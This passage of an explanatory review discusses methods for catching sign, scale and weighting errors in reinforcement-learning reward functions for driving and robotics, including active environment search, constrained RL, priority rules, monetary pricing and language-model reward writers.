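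Participants had an easier task than real designers, because the researchers showed them the trajectory to reproduce. The advantage was greatest when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types, and it largely disappeared when each contained two or all five. With three, seven or nine environments instead of five, the time saved was no longer significant, although regret was still lower.

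The method can expose sign, scale and relative-weight errors wherever they change the robot's behaviour, but it can't correct the weight of a term that makes no difference in any training environment. It has to find the best trajectory for every set of weights it considers. A motion planner can do this quickly, but a reinforcement learning agent might need a full training run each time.

### Searching for environments that expose a fault

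A designer who picks the test environments may overlook the ones where the reward fails. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, have an algorithm propose them. After each revision, it chooses the environment M with the highest value of

f(M) = H(w | answers so far) − E[H(w | answers so far and a new answer for M)]

H is entropy, which here measures uncertainty about the true weights w. The algorithm therefore queries the designer about the environment where the answer should reduce that uncertainty most.

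He and Dragan tested this with 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who designed rewards for a simulated car merging into the left lane. Over four rounds, the next environment was the algorithm's choice, a random one, or one with other cars and traffic cones close by. In new environments, the rewards designed with the algorithm's choices led to the fewest violations of seven criteria, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

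Some of the most useful environments looked easy. In one, two other cars on an otherwise empty road were enough to make the agent's car crash. In others, the car narrowly missed another vehicle without violating any of the seven criteria, so an automatic test of its behaviour would have passed it.

This search can reveal all three kinds of error, but it takes far more computation than the other checks. With 100 candidate sets of weights and 100 candidate environments, each round requires solving 10,000 planning problems. He and Dragan consider it intractable to simply solve each one with reinforcement learning instead. The search also needs a realistic collection of environments. Abouelazm and colleagues suggest that existing tools for generating critical traffic scenarios could be a first step towards automatic validation of driving rewards.

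### Constraints instead of weights

Setting weights by hand gets harder with each added requirement. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to reach a goal while meeting up to three requirements: looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time, and having energy left 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights for each requirement, from a tenth to ten times the main reward's scale.

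With only the marker requirement, all seven weights met it, and many also performed well on the main task. With the lava requirement added, only 2 of the 49 combinations met both requirements and performed well on the main task. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations did. A finer search might have found some that worked, but it would have needed more training runs.

Roy and colleagues instead let the designer state the permitted rates and have the algorithm find the weights. It maximises

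J_R − Σₖ λₖ(Jₖ − dₖ)

where J_R is the average return on the main task, Jₖ is how often the agent breaks requirement k, and dₖ is how often it may. The weight λₖ rises while the agent breaks the requirement too often and falls otherwise. Each violation counts as 1 per step, so there is no unit to get wrong and no ratio to guess. A sign error would survive, however. If a programmer counted the steps on which the agent looks at the marker as violations, the algorithm would teach it to look away.

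The designer still has to choose the rates, which is easy for "look at the marker 90% of the time" but difficult for crashes. If each crossing takes 20 steps, one crash in 100,000 crossings is one crash in 2 million steps. A batch of a few thousand training steps would almost never contain a crash at that rate, so the algorithm could not measure whether the car met the requirement.

Training can also become unstable, because a requirement's weight can grow very large if the agent takes a long time to discover how to meet it. Roy and colleagues prevent this by making all the weights, including the main task's, add up to 1. But with many requirements, the main task then has almost no weight until the agent meets the requirements, so they add success at the main task as another requirement.

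### Strict priorities

A strict priority order also removes the need for weights. The agent compares its options on safety first and considers comfort only when choosing between equally safe options, so no amount of comfort can make up for a crash.

Taken literally, a strict order that puts safety first would keep the car parked, because any drive carries some risk. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a driving agent that has a threshold for each objective, so it can treat all sufficiently safe options as equal. The designer has to tune these thresholds by hand, and a strict order can't represent two equally important objectives.

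They recommend rulebooks, which arrange rules by priority in a graph and need no thresholds. The successful uses they cite are in planning software for cars, not in reinforcement learning. Priorities prevent the relative-weight error in which many small rewards outweigh a crash, but the designer can still put the rules in the wrong order.

### Money as a common unit

Knox and colleagues propose expressing every term in money, which would make scale and relative-weight errors easier to see because each weight becomes a price that people can judge. In Isele and colleagues' intersection reward, the penalty for a collision equals the penalty for 200 seconds of waiting. If a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour (an invented figure), that is $1.11. In the roundabout reward, the collision penalty equals the penalty for ten seconds of standing still, or about 6 cents at the same rate.

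By contrast, the US Department of Transportation puts the cost of one death at $11.6 million, as much as 66 years of delay. Most collisions kill nobody, so the average collision should cost much less than $11.6 million, but certainly more than $1.11. A designer can do this calculation for any reward that has a time penalty, even without writing the other terms in dollars.

Using money for the whole reward is harder, because someone has to price even discomfort and minor traffic violations. Pricing also does not prevent sign errors, because a programmer can add a dollar cost that should be subtracted as easily as any other penalty.

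### Do language models repeat these errors?

The 2026 results from Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill and from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* suggest that neither detailed descriptions nor repeated revision reliably leads language models to better-aligned rewards. But these results concern the reward as a whole, so they don't show how often a model gets a sign, unit or ratio wrong. Some systems look for faults by training agents. Eureka, which *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) summarises, has GPT-4 write hundreds of candidate rewards and tests them in simulation. The same paper describes CARD, a 2025 system that also evaluates a reward by its preferences between trajectories, much as the hand-written drives do. There is less evidence on how well models review rewards, but the model that judged robot images in the *Bird's-Eye View* study did worst on high-scoring policies,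 where a reward error is hardest to notice.
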